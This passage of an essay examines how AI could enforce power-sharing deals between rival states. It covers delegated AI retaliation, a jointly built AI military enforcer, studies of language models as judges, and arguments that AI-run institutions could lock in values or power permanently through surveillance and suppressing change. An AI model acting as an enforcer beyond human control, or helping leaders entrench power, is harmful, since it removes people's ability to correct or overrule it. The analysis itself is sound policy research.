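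Nuclear weapons already have electronic locks, called permissive action links, that prevent anyone from firing them without authorisation. The government keeps the codes, so these locks restrain individual officers but don't provide a foreclosure guarantee, which has to lock out the government itself.

### Retaliation without a fresh decision

A state can also bind itself to punish its rival. In *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, Moorhouse (2026) proposes that each side could hand decisions about retaliation to AI systems that would retaliate even when doing so no longer served that side's interests.

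Suppose Westmark threatens to disable some of Norland's data centres if Norland exceeds its share. The numbers below show each side's gain or loss compared with keeping the agreement.

| Outcome | Norland | Westmark |
|---|---|---|
| Norland keeps to its share | 0 | 0 |
| Norland exceeds it and Westmark does nothing | +4 | −3 |
| Norland exceeds it and Westmark retaliates | −6 | −5 |

Once Norland has switched on the extra chips, Westmark's leaders would lose 5 by retaliating and 3 by letting the breach pass, so they let it pass. Norland foresees this and cheats. If Westmark has already given the decision to an AI system that will certainly retaliate, Norland can expect to lose 6 by cheating, so it keeps to its share. In this example, Westmark never has to retaliate.

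Moorhouse compares the idea to "Dead Hand", a Soviet system meant to ensure nuclear retaliation even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. An AI version could be far less crude, because it could match its response to the size of the breach. For example, it might respond to Norland's 200,000 chips by switching on 200,000 that Westmark holds in reserve. This would restore the balance and, if done by mistake, would do less harm than attacking Norland's data centres.

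Westmark alone would control this system. If Norland believed that Westmark's leaders would switch it off at the last moment, the threat would be no more credible than before. If the leaders could not switch it off, every false alarm would lead to retaliation. With a 5% chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one in twenty years is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The system would be most dangerous when a human would have waited for better evidence.

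Norland also needs to know that the system exists and what will trigger it. Moorhouse acknowledges that this kind of self-binding still requires verification, because each side now has to inspect the other's enforcement system instead of its ordinary conduct. An inspection detailed enough to convince Norland might also show it how to disable the system.

### An enforcer that both rivals build

The remaining design creates a third party that can enforce agreements between states, which they have always lacked. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that rivals who disagree about much else could jointly design AI systems around a compromise, then give those systems the means to enforce it, including military force. Moorhouse imagines the United States and China building an impartial, AI-controlled military powerful enough to deter either country from breaking a deal.

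In the invented agreement, the joint enforcer would monitor both states' data centres. When Norland exceeded its share, the enforcer might first order it to switch off the extra chips, then cut their power supply, and finally destroy the warehouse if Norland resisted. The enforcer would attack without an order from either government, and neither could call off the attack alone.

Choosing a safe size for such a force is hard, because any force strong enough to decide a war against a cheat can also decide it in favour of whoever gains control of the force. Suppose that Norland and Westmark each have a military strength of 100. An enforcer with a strength of 60 could not defeat Norland alone, but with Westmark's help it would have 160 against 100. If Norland captured the enforcer, Norland would have 160 against Westmark's 100. An enforcer with a strength of 120 could defeat either state without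 help, but neither state could resist it alone if it malfunctioned.

Moorhouse accepts that capturing a human world police force would have been "the highest-stakes game in town". An AI enforcer might avoid this problem if the two sides designed it together, because they could in principle make its motives tamper-proof and easy to verify. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that designers could test an AI system in many simulated crises, including ones meant to provoke bad behaviour, and might eventually be able to read its thoughts directly. The system could also lack the human desire for status or survival. But an armed enforcer with a mistaken goal would be far worse than an unenforced treaty, and the paper describes only what might be possible after enough research. It says that people do not yet know how to control advanced AI reliably.

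The two states would also have to decide in advance who could change the enforcer's instructions. The obvious choice is to require both governments to approve any change. They could then agree on a new split, but either could also keep the old one indefinitely by withholding consent. If the enforcer accepted no new orders, the governments could not change the split even if both wanted to.

A gentler approach would be for Norland and Westmark to merge their computing resources. They could put all their chips in shared data centres with staff from both countries, so neither could easily add 200,000 more chips without the other noticing. Moorhouse mentions a proposal by Goldstein and Salib for major powers to develop frontier AI jointly, and points to the European Union, whose members gradually merged functions such as trade policy partly to make war between them less thinkable. However, the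 state whose soldiers were nearest to the shared data centres could seize them.

Moorhouse is unsure whether any combination of these methods could hold a power-sharing deal together, but is more hopeful than not. Political leaders might reject the most promising methods as too strange and untested. No state has built an AI-controlled joint enforcer.

### The designs beside constitutions and treaties

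If chips had a shared ruleset and a joint enforcer, no single government would control the rule, because no state could lawfully switch the chips off on its own. But a hidden flaw could do more damage in this design than in the others.

| Device | Who detects a breach | Who acts on it | Who can change the rule | Main weakness | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermajority clause | Courts, opponents and citizens | Courts, and people willing to resist | A large enough majority | A ruler can replace the whole constitution | Exists |
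| Eternity clause | Courts, opponents and citizens | Courts, and people willing to resist | Nobody on paper, but judges or a new constitution in practice | It lasts only while people honour it | Exists |
| Treaty | The other parties and any inspectors | The other parties | All parties together, though one can usually leave | Lawful withdrawal | Exists |
| Treaty-following AI | The agent, before it acts | The agent, by refusing | The parties or their tribunal, though a state can usually leave | Humans or other agents can do the work | Proposed, though models that follow written rules exist |
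| Chips used for verification | Chips and inspectors | The other government | The governments, though either can stop complying | Sudden collapse into a race | Prototypes of some checks |
| Chips that enforce a ruleset | The chip | The chip, by not running | The states whose signatures it requires | A flaw may free only one side | Proposed, though some security parts exist |
| Escrow | The host and inspectors | The host | The owner and host together | The deposit may be too small | Proposed for AI chips |
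| Automatic penalty | Sensors | An automatic switch | The state that built it, unless locked out | False alarms and faked evidence | Proposed, with a partial precedent in the Iran deal |
| Foreclosure guarantee | Rivals, who check that the lock is intact | The lock | Nobody, if it works | New systems built without the lock | Proposed, though weapon locks that governments control exist |
| Delegated retaliation | The injured side's AI | The injured side's AI | The state that built it, unless locked out | False alarms | Proposed, with a cruder Soviet precedent |
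| Jointly built enforcer | The enforcer | The enforcer, by force | Both states together, if its design allows | Capture or a mistaken goal | Proposed |

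## What happens when a case arises that the drafters did not foresee?

An enforcer can apply a rule only to cases the rule covers. Norland and Westmark, the two invented rivals, capped AI chips of a standard type and required a licence signed by both governments for each chip. Suppose that ten years later a company in Norland builds a processor that computes with light. It trains AI models as well as the standard chips do, but the agreement's definition of a chip does not cover it, so it can run without a licence. Norland's government orders 500,000 of these processors. Westmark considers this an evasion of the cap, and Norland replies that the text allows it. Better sensors or a stronger enforcer would not settle the dispute, because the two governments disagree about what the agreement prohibits.

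### The right to decide what a contract leaves out

Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not specify what each party must do in every possible circumstance. Oliver Hart and John Moore developed the theory of such contracts in the 1980s and 1990s, partly building on Hart's work with Sanford Grossman. They started from the observation that practically all contracts are incomplete. People cannot foresee every event, and they may be unable to describe even a foreseen event precisely or prove to a court that it has happened. A great deal therefore depends on who has the right to decide matters the contract does not cover. Hart and Moore call this right the residual right of control. It normally comes with ownership, so a landlord, for example, decides whatever the lease does not mention.

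Suppose a power station can spend 30 on boilers that suit the coal from a nearby mine, and will gain 50 from them if the mine keeps supplying it. Later a new pollution law requires somebody to wash the coal, which the supply contract never mentioned. If the mine's owner is free to refuse, he can demand half of the 50 for agreeing. The station would then get 25 after spending 30, so it will not buy the boilers if it expects this. If the station owns the mine, it can order the washing and come out 20 ahead. But the mine's manager then has less reason to improve the mine, because the station will collect the gains. Hart and Moore conclude that the right to decide such cases should go to the party whose investment matters most, and that any way of assigning it will discourage someone from investing.

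In a political settlement, the boilers correspond to whatever a party gives up in reliance on the deal, such as the weapons a rebel army hands in or the chip factories Westmark closes. If the other side can decide the unforeseen cases, it can gradually take back what it conceded. Requiring both sides to agree doesn't solve this, because something must happen while they disagree. Under the chip licences, anything outside the definition runs freely, so Norland has the residual right over light-based processors even though nobody intended that.

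Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole objected in 1999 that parties who cannot describe future events may still be able to predict how much they could gain or lose from them. They could then write a contract that asks each party to report the facts when they arise and penalises false reports. This generally works best if the parties cannot later agree to drop the penalties, but they usually can. Machine enforcement might prevent that, so in theory it could make contracts more complete. But the parties would still have to predict the range of possible gains and losses, and two governments could hardly do that for technologies that nobody has imagined.

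### The DAO

The best-known test of a self-executing agreement took place in 2016 on Ethereum, a network of thousands of computers that keep identical copies of a ledger. Ethereum has its own currency, ether, and runs programs called smart contracts, which move money without anyone's approval when their conditions are met. Some of its supporters said that "code is law", meaning that whatever a program permits is allowed.

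The DAO, short for "decentralised autonomous organisation", was an investment fund that consisted of such a program. People bought tokens with ether and used them to vote on which projects to finance. The fund had no directors who could move the money on their own authority. Under its published terms, the code was the agreement and any description in English was only explanatory. The DAO raised about 12 million ether, then worth about $150 million, in a sale from 30 April to 28 May 2016.

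Investors who disliked the majority's decisions could leave by moving their share into a new fund, known as a child DAO. The program paid departing investors before reducing their recorded balances. On 17 June an unknown attacker exploited this sequence with a program that responded to each payment by requesting another before The DAO had updated its records. If the balance was 100, The DAO sent 100, received a second request while the recorded balance was still 100, and sent 100 again. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether this way, nearly a third of the fund, worth roughly $50 million.

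The next day somebody who claimed to be the attacker published an open letter. The writer said they had used a feature of the code, had a legal right to the ether, and would sue anyone who took it. Nobody established who wrote the letter. The argument was reasonable on The DAO's own terms, since the program had done what its code specified.

The code also required ether in a new child DAO to stay there for about four weeks, which gave everyone else time to respond. A group of volunteers used the same flaw to remove most of the remaining ether before another thief could. Ethereum's developers first proposed that the computers processing transactions refuse any that moved The DAO's money, but they dropped the plan when researchers found it would make the network easy to overload. They then proposed a hard fork, a change to the network's rules that is incompatible with the old software. The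 fork would move the stolen and rescued ether into a new contract, from which investors could reclaim what they had paid.

Supporters of the fork said that almost everyone could recognise a theft. Opponents said that if people could rewrite the ledger for a good cause, they could also rewrite it for a bad one. In an informal vote weighted by ether holdings, more than 85% of the vote favoured the fork, but holders of only about a twentieth of all ether took part. The vote was not binding. Each operator had to choose which software to run, and on 20 July most chose the fork.

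A minority kept running the old software. Their version of the ledger, Ethereum Classic, still exists, and the attacker kept the coins on it. Anyone who owned ether before the split owned the same amount on each version after it.

The DAO did badly on all three tests of a binding device. Its code detected no breach, because the code permitted what happened. The people running the network acted instead and changed the rule. No document gave them the residual right to decide unforeseen cases, but they had held it all along, and they could exercise it because the program ran on computers they controlled. Rival states might design a joint enforcer so that no government controlled its computers, and then nobody could rescue them from a similar mistake.

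An informal power to override is also unpredictable. In November 2017 a user accidentally disabled a shared program that several hundred Ethereum wallets depended on, which froze about 514,000 ether, then worth around $150 million. The mistake was at least as innocent as the one The DAO's investors had made, but this time Ethereum's users could not agree on a fork, and the money remained frozen.

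#### Flexible contracts and the people who hold the key

The DAO's code contained a bug, but correct code can be costly too. In *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility* (2017), the lawyer Jeremy Sklaroff argues that ordinary contracts are cheap partly because they are vague and people enforce them loosely. A supplier who promises "reasonable efforts" need not negotiate over every possible cause of delay, and a customer may overlook one late delivery to keep a good supplier. The parties to a smart contract must settle these questions in advance, and the code then enforces their answers every time, so they pay more for drafting and cannot be lenient.

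Programmers have since made many smart contracts upgradeable. Users send their requests to a fixed address, which passes them on to a second program containing the actual rules. Whoever holds the administrator's key can redirect the address to a new program. Some projects require several people to sign each change or let token holders vote on it. Many also delay each change by a few days so that users can withdraw their money first. Upgrades let programmers fix bugs, but users have to trust the keyholders, which smart contracts were supposed to make unnecessary. Norland and Westmark face the same tradeoff when they decide who may sign updates to their chips.

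### Could a language model fill the gap?

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. "Drive no faster than 100 kilometres an hour" is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. Ordinary code can apply only rules, but a large language model can also apply standards. Norland and Westmark could therefore agree that neither may gain computing capacity "by means that defeat the purpose of the cap" and let a model decide whether using light-based processors does so. The model would then hold the residual right. The parties' willingness to accept this would depend on how the model decides hard cases, which researchers have studied in a fair number of experiments.

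#### Models as strict judges

Early models followed the law strictly. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. Participants decided an appeal in a war crimes case, and the researchers varied whether the file made the defendant sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. The judges were influenced by sympathy for the defendant but not by precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of sympathy, much as law students had in the same experiment.

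Prompting did not change this. Posner and Saran tried asking the model to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and told it outright to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts and then dismissed them as legally irrelevant, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary of the study that they had Claude write. In a later experiment, judges had to work out which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. They gave inconsistent answers and sometimes made mistakes, while the AI models made none, as Posner reported in an April 2026 lecture described in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

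A larger study found that the instructions mattered more than *Judge AI* suggested. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and ignored the law when told to decide according to justice. The human participants balanced the two. The models became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy or to predict what a judge would do, but they were still much more rigid than people.

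The models also varied less than people did. In the sentencing study *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), every model stayed closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges did. Because nobody knows the correct sentence, this shows only that the models were typical, though the study treats it as a sign of accuracy.

Models from 2026 agree with courts much more often. *JusticeAxis*, an October 2026 benchmark by Tu, Zhang and colleagues, collected 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries and tested models on 128 of them. For each case, lawyers supplied the court's actual decision, a judgment that applied the statute's default outcome regardless of the circumstances, and a judgment that relied on grounds the law or the evidence did not support. The benchmark recorded which of the three was closest to each model's outcome.

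| Model | Closest to the court | Closest to the statute's default | Closest to the unsupported judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85 | 15 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 19 | 39 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 26 | 58 |

The four commercial models made 53 errors in total, and in 39 of them they applied the statute's default. The three open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, erred mostly in the other direction. So the strictness that Posner and Saran found in 2025 seems to persist in the best models, although it now affects far fewer cases. However, these cases involved ordinary crimes under existing statutes. The case of the light-based processor is harder because the text's default outcome is itself in dispute.

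A party that wants to keep its share of a settlement may well prefer a strict judge. Such a judge would have protected the Honduran term limit in 2015, when human judges found arguments for setting it aside. Such a judge would also let Norland use its new processors.

#### The same question in different words

A model's answer to a close question can also depend on chance. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) had three models decide 500 US appeals on which the judges had split. Each model decided every case 20 times, with identical text and settings meant to remove randomness. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers in 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o in 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 in 50.4%. A legal expert who read pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound analysis in them, only differences in the weight given to each argument.

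Taking a majority vote across repeated runs can hide this kind of instability. If a model favours Norland in 70% of runs, a majority of 21 separate runs will favour Norland about 97% of the time. The result is predictable but no more likely to be what the parties meant. Posner objects to leaving such cases to a machine at all. He told his audience that where a case could go either way, "I want a human to flip the coin so we ..."

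Small changes in wording had larger effects. In one US case, a court had to decide whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, and Judge Kevin Newsom asked an AI model for the word's ordinary meaning. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested this practice by putting nine versions of a question about each of 138 insurance scenarios to 15 models. One version might ask whether the customer was covered, and another whether he was not covered. A model's answers agreed across all nine versions in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. GPT-4, the best of the group, was consistent in 5 of its 138 scenarios. With the plainest wording, its answers could predict what most people thought in 83% of scenarios, while always guessing "covered" would have been right in 61%.

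These results exaggerate the problem for current models. Most of the 15 models were small, one was GPT-2, and some versions of the question would confuse a person too, such as whether you disagree that somebody is not covered. But the study also warns that a party can try different wordings until it gets the answer it wants, and better models will not necessarily prevent this. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) also objects that asking a model for the ordinary meaning of a word assumes there is one correct answer, when the word may be disputed because there isn't one.

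The choice of legal method can matter more than the wording of the question. Coan and Surden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to decide two questions from recent US Supreme Court cases, on abortion and on race in university admissions. Each model answered each question under four descriptions of how a judge should interpret the Constitution, and the two models agreed with each other every time. On abortion, both upheld the existing right when the prompt named no method. Both rejected it when asked to follow originalism, which looks to the text's public meaning at the time of its adoption. When the prompt added that this meaning is often unclear and that judges may then rely on precedent, both upheld the right again.

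Coan and Surden then presented standard counterarguments and asked the models to reconsider. Both models reversed their answers in all eight cases. The demonstration was small, used 2024 models, and gave them only one side's case, which encouraged them to change their answers. Its main lesson does not depend on the models' weaknesses. Coan and Surden propose a "law of conservation of judgment", which says that handing a decision to a machine moves the value judgments to another stage instead of removing them. If Norland and Westmark use a model to interpret their cap, they will have to agree on the model's instructions, and each will want the method that favours its own reading.

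#### The side with the better advocate

In a real dispute, both sides would argue before the model. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested what happens when one side argues better. They chose 15 cases on which appeal judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four AI models of differing skill wrote 1,200 arguments for the two sides. Twenty judge set-ups, using models up to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, then decided cases in which a different advocate model argued each side.

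The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so with a judge unaffected by their skill, each would have won about half the time. The stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and over 90% of the time. Large commercial models were among the judges that were harder to sway, with the stronger advocate winning about 60% to 63% of the time on average.

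Suttle and Lillis stress that a judge who cannot be persuaded is no use either. People also win cases by hiring better lawyers, and some models may have looked resistant only because they could not tell a good argument from a bad one. But an advantage of this size could matter in a long settlement. If Norland had the better advocate and won 60% of 50 close disputes, it would win 30 instead of 25, and each ruling could serve as a precedent for the next. A state that pulled ahead in AI could therefore shift the settlement in its favour without breaking its terms.

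### How would an agent interpret a treaty?

Articles 31 to 33 of the Vienna Convention give states shared rules for interpreting treaties, and *Treaty-Following AI* considers having agents apply them by default. An agent ordered to install Norland's light-based processors would start with the ordinary meaning of the treaty's terms, unless the parties had clearly intended a special one. The definition of a chip would favour Norland. But Article 31 also requires the agent to interpret the treaty in good faith and to read its terms in context, which includes the preamble and annexes, and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. A preamble promising equal computing capacity would favour Westmark.

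Next, under Article 31, the agent would consider any later agreement between the parties about the treaty's meaning, and any later practice that shows they agree on it. If both governments had already counted some other unusual processor towards the cap, Westmark's case would be stronger. If the meaning was still ambiguous, or the result manifestly absurd, Article 32 would let the agent consult the negotiating record. If the treaty was in several languages, the agent would presume under Article 33 that its terms mean the same in each.

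The Convention gives these considerations no numerical weights. The interpreter has to balance text against purpose, and Katz and Zamir's models did badly on a similar task.

Human judges have used this freedom to deal with unforeseen cases. An 1858 treaty gave Costa Rica the right to navigate Nicaragua's San Juan River for purposes of commerce. The two countries later disagreed about whether the right covered boats carrying tourists, which nobody had in mind in 1858. In 2009 the International Court of Justice ruled that it did. The court reasoned that states which use a general word like "commerce" in a treaty with no end date must expect its meaning to develop.

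When no court can rule on what a treaty means, each government can adopt the reading it prefers. The ABM Treaty of 1972 banned the development and testing of space-based missile defences, and it defined a defence system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. In 1985, when the Reagan administration wanted to test space-based lasers, its lawyers argued from this phrase and the negotiating record that the ban covered only the technology of 1972. Leading senators and several of the treaty's American negotiators disagreed, and in 1993 the Clinton administration returned to the stricter reading. An American treaty-following agent could have blocked or allowed the tests, depending on which administration's lawyers had written its instructions.

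*Treaty-Following AI* therefore also considers writing special rules of interpretation into the treaty. The treaty's tribunal could give both states' agents one authoritative answer, but it would be slow. The case about the San Juan River took nearly four years, and in that time Norland's 500,000 processors could have trained several generations of AI models. The treaty would need a default rule for disputed orders while a case was pending. If agents had to refuse these orders, Westmark could hold up lawful projects just by objecting. If agents could carry them out, Norland might gain an irreversible lead before it lost the case. A joint commission of the two governments could act faster, and Article 31 would give weight to whatever it agreed, but either government could block agreement.

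Agents could also change the treaty's meaning without anyone deciding to. If agents on both sides treated thousands of small borderline cases as lawful and neither government noticed or objected, a tribunal might later find that the parties had accepted this reading through their practice. To prevent this, the treaty could include a clause that an agent's conduct is not evidence of what its government agreed to.

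### Storing the drafters' minds

Courts and agents have to infer what the drafters wanted. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that future institutions could instead ask the drafters, or a close substitute for them. The substitute could be a whole-brain emulation, which is a working software copy of a particular person's brain and does not yet exist, or an AI designed to give clear judgments about new situations in line with the drafters' aims. The institution would keep many copies of the emulation or AI in different places and use error correction to prevent any loss of information.

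When a new case arose, the institution would start a fresh copy of the AI and tell it only what it needed to know to judge the case. This copy would have had no chance to change since the founding. Since the briefing might influence the answer, the institution could start several copies, brief them differently, and let some advise on how to brief the others. The copies would then discuss the case.

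This could work very well for the light-based processors. A stored negotiator might say at once that the cap was about computing capacity and that nobody had cared what the chips were made of. No later government could influence the answer by appointing friendlier judges, as the ruling party in Honduras did. But a settlement between rivals has at least two authors, who may have meant different things.

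Parties sometimes sign an agreement only because its text lets each side read it differently. In the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, Northern Ireland's parties promised to use any influence they had to get paramilitary groups to give up their weapons within two years. Many unionists understood this to mean that Sinn Féin, the party linked to the Irish Republican Army, could not hold ministerial office until the IRA had begun to disarm. Sinn Féin denied that the text set this condition. The dispute delayed the new government and then helped bring about its suspension, and the IRA did not finish disarming until 2005. Yet the parties would probably not have signed a text that settled the question. Had they stored a mind from each side to interpret the agreement, the two would have disagreed about this clause, while a single mind that knew the answer would have given one side good reason not to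 sign.

A copy of a negotiator from 1998 would need a long briefing before it could judge a dispute about AI-controlled police drones, and whoever wrote the briefing could influence the result. The experiments on wording suggest by how much. Briefing several copies differently would expose some of that influence. But the more a copy learns about the intervening years, the more likely it is to change its mind, as the original person might have. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that some copies might come to doubt the institution's founding principles, and that a sufficiently conservative institution could keep them away from whatever caused the doubt. The next section discusses such methods of preventing value drift. If an institution used them here, it would consult copies of the founders only while those copies still held their original views.

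A system that perfectly preserves the drafters' intentions may preserve ones they would later have abandoned. Portugal's 1976 constitution protected collective ownership, and the two parties that ended this protection in 1989 had both voted for the original text. If Portugal had stored the minds of those parties' 1976 deputies and given them the final say, they might well have forbidden the change that their own parties, and perhaps some of the same people, wanted by 1989.

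## Would machine enforcement make a settlement permanent?

Storing the drafters' minds is one part of a larger argument in *AGI and Lock-in*. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, people could build institutions that pursue a chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. AGI here means AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. The goal might be to uphold a constitution, a ban on certain weapons or the division of power in a peace treaty. They argue only that this would be feasible, not that anyone will do it, and they allow that the necessary technology might come some time after AGI.

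### How rarely would it have to fail?

National constitutions have a median life of about 19 years. If the risk of failure, p, is the same every year, then (1 − p)¹⁹ = 0.5, and p is about 3.6%. To have even odds of lasting a million years, a constitution would need a yearly risk of about 0.00007%, some 50,000 times lower.

| What the parties want | Highest yearly risk they can accept | Compared with a typical constitution |
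|---|---|---|
| Even odds of 19 years | 3.6% | The same |
| A 95% chance of 20 years | 0.26% | 14 times lower |
| Even odds of 1,000 years | 0.07% | 50 times lower |
| Even odds of a million years | 0.00007% | 50,000 times lower |

Reassuring a rival through twenty dangerous years is therefore a far more modest goal than permanence, though still well beyond what most constitutions achieve.

A constant yearly risk is a simplification that advanced AI could make misleading. Wars and shifts of power come largely from people thinking, organising and inventing, and *AGI and Lock-in* points out that machines could do all of this much faster. If events ran ten times faster, a typical constitution's yearly risk would rise from 3.6% to about 31%, and half of all constitutions would fail within two years. Leaders might then build much more stable institutions just to stay in power for the rest of their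 lives. Once those institutions existed, making them last far longer might take little extra effort.

### Four premises

The argument starts with storage. An institution that keeps its goal as digital data can copy it to many places and replace any copy it loses. If it keeps ten copies, and each independently has a 1% chance of being destroyed in a given year, the chance of losing all ten that year is 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. Computers can protect calculations similarly by performing each step several times on separate hardware and keeping the most common answer. The number of repetitions needed for each step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a billion steps to a billion billion roughly doubles it. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy the goal. The three researchers consider this premise solid.

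The researchers are less sure that people can build AI systems that share the institution's goal. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, but the researchers think lock-in requires only an easier version of the problem. Human-level AI would be enough, and it would not have to compete with more carelessly built systems, because a dominant institution could ban those. Designers could also spend years studying how a single system works. The AI's values would not have to match the founders' exactly. An AI that enforces a weapons ban can misjudge a few unusual cases as long as it stops every flagrant violation. The researchers think people could probably solve this easier problem with enough time and money.

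Even an AI that starts with the right goal may lose it through value drift, a gradual change in the goals it pursues. Error correction preserves stored data, but an AI that acts in the world has to keep learning. If its goals are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as human goals seem to be, learning may change them. The institution could limit this drift by resetting most systems to a tested state after each task. If a job required long experience, less experienced copies could supervise the system doing it.

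Copies with different experiences could also vote on important decisions. If each has a 1% chance of having drifted, and they drift independently, a majority of nine copies will have drifted in only about one in 80 million votes. But voting does not help if the same argument would persuade every copy. If the chance of meeting such an argument were 0.1% a year, the institution would have about a 50% chance of lasting 700 years, however many copies voted.

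An institution that was fearful enough could refuse to consider dangerous arguments. *AGI and Lock-in* describes how such an institution might halt progress in philosophy, and in the extreme case all technological and social change, so that it would never face a question its founders had not answered. The researchers are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could stagnate completely. More generally, they think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate any drift it wanted to, but they admit they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift.

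The argument's remaining premise is dominance, meaning that the institution has no military or economic rival. The question is whether anyone could later overthrow it. Loyal AI systems would do all the work the institution depended on, so a strike or a desertion could not bring it down. It could also afford to watch everyone. In 2022, renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour, so a full-time AI watcher for one person would have cost about $88,000 a year. Computing prices have historically fallen 6-fold to 300-fold per decade. At those rates, the watcher would cost about $300 to $15,000 a year by 2032.

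The researchers doubt that the institution would need to go that far. It might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for space without permission. They also consider this premise solid. Their main doubt is about cybersecurity, because a single hack might do worldwide damage when power is so centralised. They also make an exception for alien civilisations, which could be stronger than anything on Earth.

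Natural disasters also matter over such long periods. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an estimate that nature has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction or an irreversible collapse this century. At that rate, humanity's chance of surviving a million years would be 37%. An institution run by AI should do better, because germs could not infect it and nuclear power could keep it running if dust from an asteroid impact or volcanic eruption blocked the sun for years.

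### What ended earlier regimes

Together, the premises would remove several of the causes that have ended past regimes.

| Cause | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion | Nazi Germany, meant to last a thousand years, fell after 12 | A dominant institution has no rival strong enough to invade |
| Death of leaders | New leaders changed Soviet and Chinese communism | AI systems do not age, and copies survive accidents |
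| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | No new invention would give a weak faction enough of an advantage |
| Mutiny | Officers deserted James II in 1688 | The soldiers and officials are AI systems that share the institution's goal |

Researchers disagree about how much some of these causes mattered. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which *AGI and Lock-in* also cites, suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age.

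Mutiny matters most for a political settlement, because the human soldiers and officials who enforce it can stop believing in it. Loyal machines would remove that risk, but they would defend a bad settlement as reliably as a good one.

The dominance premise does not fit a settlement between rivals well, because neither side is dominant when they sign. Norland and Westmark would have to create a dominant institution themselves, for example by building a joint enforcer. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, suggests an alternative. The two countries could build all their military and police AI systems to obey the treaty, and each could verify that the other had done so. MacAskill thinks this would be possible in principle if researchers learned to read an AI system's goals from its internal workings. The countries would then not need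 a dominant institution, but each would have to be sure that the other had no hidden army of AI systems loyal only to its government.

### From ten years to forever

MacAskill also argues that leaders do not need permanent control at the start. Suppose the leaders of a world government can probably stay in power for 10 years. They could use that time to develop the means to stay for another 20, then use those 20 years to secure 40 more, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

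Seventeen stages would cover more than a million years. If the leaders had a 95% chance of success at each stage, they would have a 42% chance (0.95¹⁷) of getting through them all. If they also halved the risk from each stage to the next, from 5% to 2.5% and so on, they would have about a 90% chance of never losing power. This result depends on whether they could keep reducing the risk, but they would not have to know how at the beginning.

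MacAskill thinks the framers of the US Constitution might turn out to have achieved something like a permanent settlement. They wrote down liberal values that have lasted, in modified form, for more than two centuries. If the United States wins a race to superintelligence and builds AI institutions on those values, the values could last far longer.

Rivals might also reach a permanent settlement one agreement at a time, without either side winning. Norland and Westmark could begin with their cap on AI chips. After their machines enforced it successfully for a few years, the two governments could use the same machinery to limit missiles, and later to divide territory in space. Each agreement would save them money and reduce the risk of war. If some division of power was better for both than continued competition, they might prefer to settle it for good rather than leave it open to a future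 challenge. The result could be a permanent world order that nobody had proposed at the start.

The weakest step in this argument is from a useful agreement to a permanent one. A state that expects to grow stronger has a reason to wait, unless the agreement already gives it a share that reflects its future strength. A government may also be unsure what it will want in fifty years. The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow accumulated for decades and then lapsed, but they had no enforcer, so they are weak evidence about machine-enforced ones.

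A ratchet also needs time to work. If one side feared that the other would soon gain a decisive advantage, it might start a war before the first small agreements could lead to larger ones. A ratchet that worked would preserve whatever distribution of power existed at the time. Leaders whose AI systems were loyal to them personally could agree to divide the world between themselves and shut out their own citizens.

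### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson (2022) makes several objections to an earlier version of MacAskill's case in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. He argues that an institution can be immortal without having stable values. Firms, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. Software can also last forever, but in practice it "consistently rots". Hanson also sees many good reasons to doubt that AGI will keep its values in a separate module that learning cannot affect, as some people imagine.

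The resets and votes in *AGI and Lock-in* partly answer this objection, because they do not assume such a module. An institution could restart an AI system exactly as it was on the first day, which firms and nations cannot do with their founders' minds. But software often stops working properly because its surroundings change. A perfectly preserved program may not run on new hardware or recognise new kinds of input. The institution would have to prevent such changes or keep updating its systems, and each update could introduce drift.

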